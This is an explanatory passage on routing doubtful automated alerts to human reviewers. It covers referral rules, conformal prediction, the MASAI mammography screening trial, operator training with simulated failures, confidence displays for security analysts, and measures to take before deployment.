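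In the example, the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer wrongly cleared 10% of threats, referring the object in the middle row would have an expected loss of 6 units, still less than that of an alert. At 20%, the expected loss would be 11 units, more than that of an alert, so the system should sound the alert itself.

Referrals also have a greater downside when reviewers are busy, because a referral that nobody opens has the same result as a decision to clear the object. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, criticize systems that route the riskiest cases to people for assuming that those people always have the same capacity. They cite figures from the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

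Conklin and colleagues propose estimating how busy a submarine's crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. When the crew is busy, fewer low-value computer security alerts would reach them. But an intrusion could also do the most damage when the submarine is near the surface in crowded waters, so the design estimates the risk of attack separately and lets more alerts through when that risk is high. It records the alerts it withholds and requires people to review a sample regularly. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the vessel's data can predict how well its crew reviews alerts.

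Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. The classifier in the earlier example gave a 99.9994% probability that the sound of a washing machine was a drone, so the rule would not have referred that sound to a person.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, gives each object a set of possible labels instead of a single label. On average, the set contains the true label at least as often as the user has specified, for example in 90% of cases, even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Objects whose set contains both "threat" and "harmless" can go to a person.

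The method needs a collection of labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration cases. With 99 of them and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the classifier gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. A high score means the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
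3. For a new object, keep every label whose score is 0.7 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

An object with a 95% probability of being a drone and a 5% probability of being a bird gets only the label "drone". If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, it gets both labels. The guarantee holds because the new object's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label.

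That argument fails if the new cases differ from the calibration cases. A new microphone might make every sound harder to classify, so that high scores become more common. The washing machine is a worse case because its true label isn't on the list, so every possible set is wrong. If washing machines made up 20% of next month's sounds, the sets could contain the true label at most 80% of the time, whatever the stated guarantee, and operators couldn't detect the problem from the sets alone.

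Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average over all objects. If one object in 10,000 is a threat, a system that labels everything "harmless" satisfies a 99% guarantee while missing every threat.

Developers can fix this by calibrating each type of threat separately, but the method requires at least 19 calibration cases of each type for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. If developers have five examples of a new kind of bomb, they can guarantee 95% coverage only by including "bomb" in the set for every bag, which would send every bag to a person.

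### Sending doubtful mammograms to a second reader

The best evidence for directing people's attention to doubtful cases comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software therefore could not clear anyone by itself.

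*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
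| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the AI procedure reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. That is about 1.12 readings per woman, so roughly one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The trial doesn't establish that, because the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could.

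Screening in the trial found about 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 compared with 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the extra cancers would probably not have become apparent within two years. Early treatment may help some of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

The risk score often fails to pick out the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined past mammograms and found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single reader would have examined the mammograms for the other 55%, though some of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening but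 did no better on interval cancers.

Still, MASAI provides favourable evidence of a kind that most alerting systems lack. The researchers randomly assigned women and measured the result of the whole procedure, including the radiologists' mistakes. If the software's misses misled radiologists, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, the losses were too small to reduce overall detection. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the second readings and how much from the marks on the images.

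Cancer screening is easier to evaluate than threat detection and safer to automate. A missed cancer usually becomes known when the patient falls ill, whereas a company may never discover that an intruder copied its files. Tumours also don't adapt to the software, but an attacker who learned that low scores received less attention would try to get one. Developers of a baggage system could copy MASAI's rule, but they could not assume that the score would keep working against someone trying to defeat it.

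Britain is running a larger trial to test whether most mammograms need only one reader instead of two. Nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

### Checking the data and practising with failures

Operators can sometimes settle a doubtful alert by looking at the data behind it. Wiczorek and Manzey let some participants do this, which improved their decisions about alerts whether they had a binary or a likelihood alarm. The time spent checking reduced performance on the other task with the binary alarm, but not with the likelihood alarm. Participants did best when they had both the likelihood alarm and the data, probably because the alarm's grades helped them choose what to check.

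The data must be quick to read. On the Vincennes, the crew could have checked much more easily whether the airliner was climbing if the display had shown this directly instead of as a series of altitude readings.

Operators who have never seen a system fail may not check its alerts at all. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested a form of training meant to address this. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and some of them saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the necessary information each participant examined before accepting the aid's advice.

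Participants who had experienced failures checked more thoroughly, but many still did not check everything. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis had usually checked little. The experiment had few participants, so it is better evidence that the training changes how people check than that it prevents accidents.

A trainee may never see a reliable system make a mistake, so trainers have to add errors to the training. They should also tell trainees how rare those errors are in real use, or trainees may come to distrust a good system. The added errors should also include misses and alerts that point to the wrong place.

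### Confidence displays for security analysts

Many security tools show a confidence score beside each alert, but an analyst can't tell from a score of 20% alone what to do. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating is 1/11, or about 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display that first corrects the score to match the observed frequency of attacks, then recommends an action based on how bad each kind of error is.

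They tested the idea by simulation on a public dataset of network traffic. No analysts took part. Each display was represented by a fixed rule for passing an alert on, with these results for one of their two classifiers:

| Display | Rule that stands in for the analyst | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Pass on at 50% or more | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncorrected confidence | Pass on at 70% or more | 27,509 | 7,681 |
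| Corrected confidence and recommendation | Pass on at 9.1% or more | 77 | 18,007 |

The last rule does much better if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. But the simulation assumed that analysts would always follow the recommendation, and that assumption most needs testing. It also assumed that people who see uncorrected confidence wait until it reaches 70%.

The simulation didn't include the 9.1% threshold with uncorrected scores, so it can't show how much the correction contributed. The design also has a safety rule that passes on uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold. "Uncertain" is defined as a probability of 45% to 55%, which is far above 9.1%, so the rule never changes a decision.

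This many false alarms could be a serious problem in practice. The dataset's two standard parts contain 37,000 and 56,000 harmless records, so 18,007 false alarms is at least 32% of the harmless records in either part. Attacks make up more than half of the records in both parts, but they are rare on a real network, where a rule that flagged a third of harmless traffic would make the true alerts hard to find among the false ones. Corrected probabilities would have to be refitted to the real base rate, which would move most of those harmless records below the threshold.

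Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test the displays by having 25 students and 15 security practitioners judge the same alerts with each one. The results could show whether people follow the recommendations.

### What to measure before deployment

An organisation can test a new system by running it silently on its own data before operators see any alerts. The easiest measure is the number of alerts per hour. At a checkpoint lane that handles 150 bags an hour, the false-alarm rates of 6–20% that Huegli and colleagues give for explosives detectors would produce 9 to 30 false alerts. If each took three minutes to resolve, they would add 27 to 90 minutes of work every hour, and at the top of that range one person could not keep up. The busiest hour matters more than the average, because that is when operators start to skip checks.

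The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, has to be calculated for the real base rate, because the value from a test can be very misleading. In Zhou's test, 30% of the images contained a prohibited item, so 27 of the 90% reliable system's 34 alerts were correct, or 79%. If only one bag in 10,000 contained a prohibited item, the same hit and false-alarm rates would mean that only about one alert in 1,100 was correct.

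Testers cannot count misses in a silent trial unless they know which objects were threats. They have to add known threats, such as mock bombs in bags or simulated attacks on a network, and report the misses separately for each type. Otherwise, they could report a 95% hit rate for a system that found all of 380 guns and none of 20 ceramic knives. To show a miss rate below 1% for each type, they need 300 threats of that type.

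Tests of the system alone don't show whether its alerts help operators. To find out, evaluators need to compare the person alone, the system alone and the two together on comparable cases, under the operator's normal workload. They should record how long each decision takes and look separately at the cases where the system is wrong, because a good average could hide a large increase in missed threats that the operator would have found without help.

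Douer and Meyer offer a way to measure how much the operator contributes to the decision:

human share = uncertainty about the operator's decision, given the system's output / uncertainty about the operator's decision without it

The share is 0 for an operator who always follows the system and 1 for one whose decisions are unrelated to its output. If alerts and silence are equally common and the operator overrules 5% of each, the share is about 0.29. A high share isn't necessarily good, because an operator who tossed a coin would also have a share of 1. But if the share is close to 0 and the operator and system together do no better than the system alone, the operator adds very little, even if the procedures require human control.
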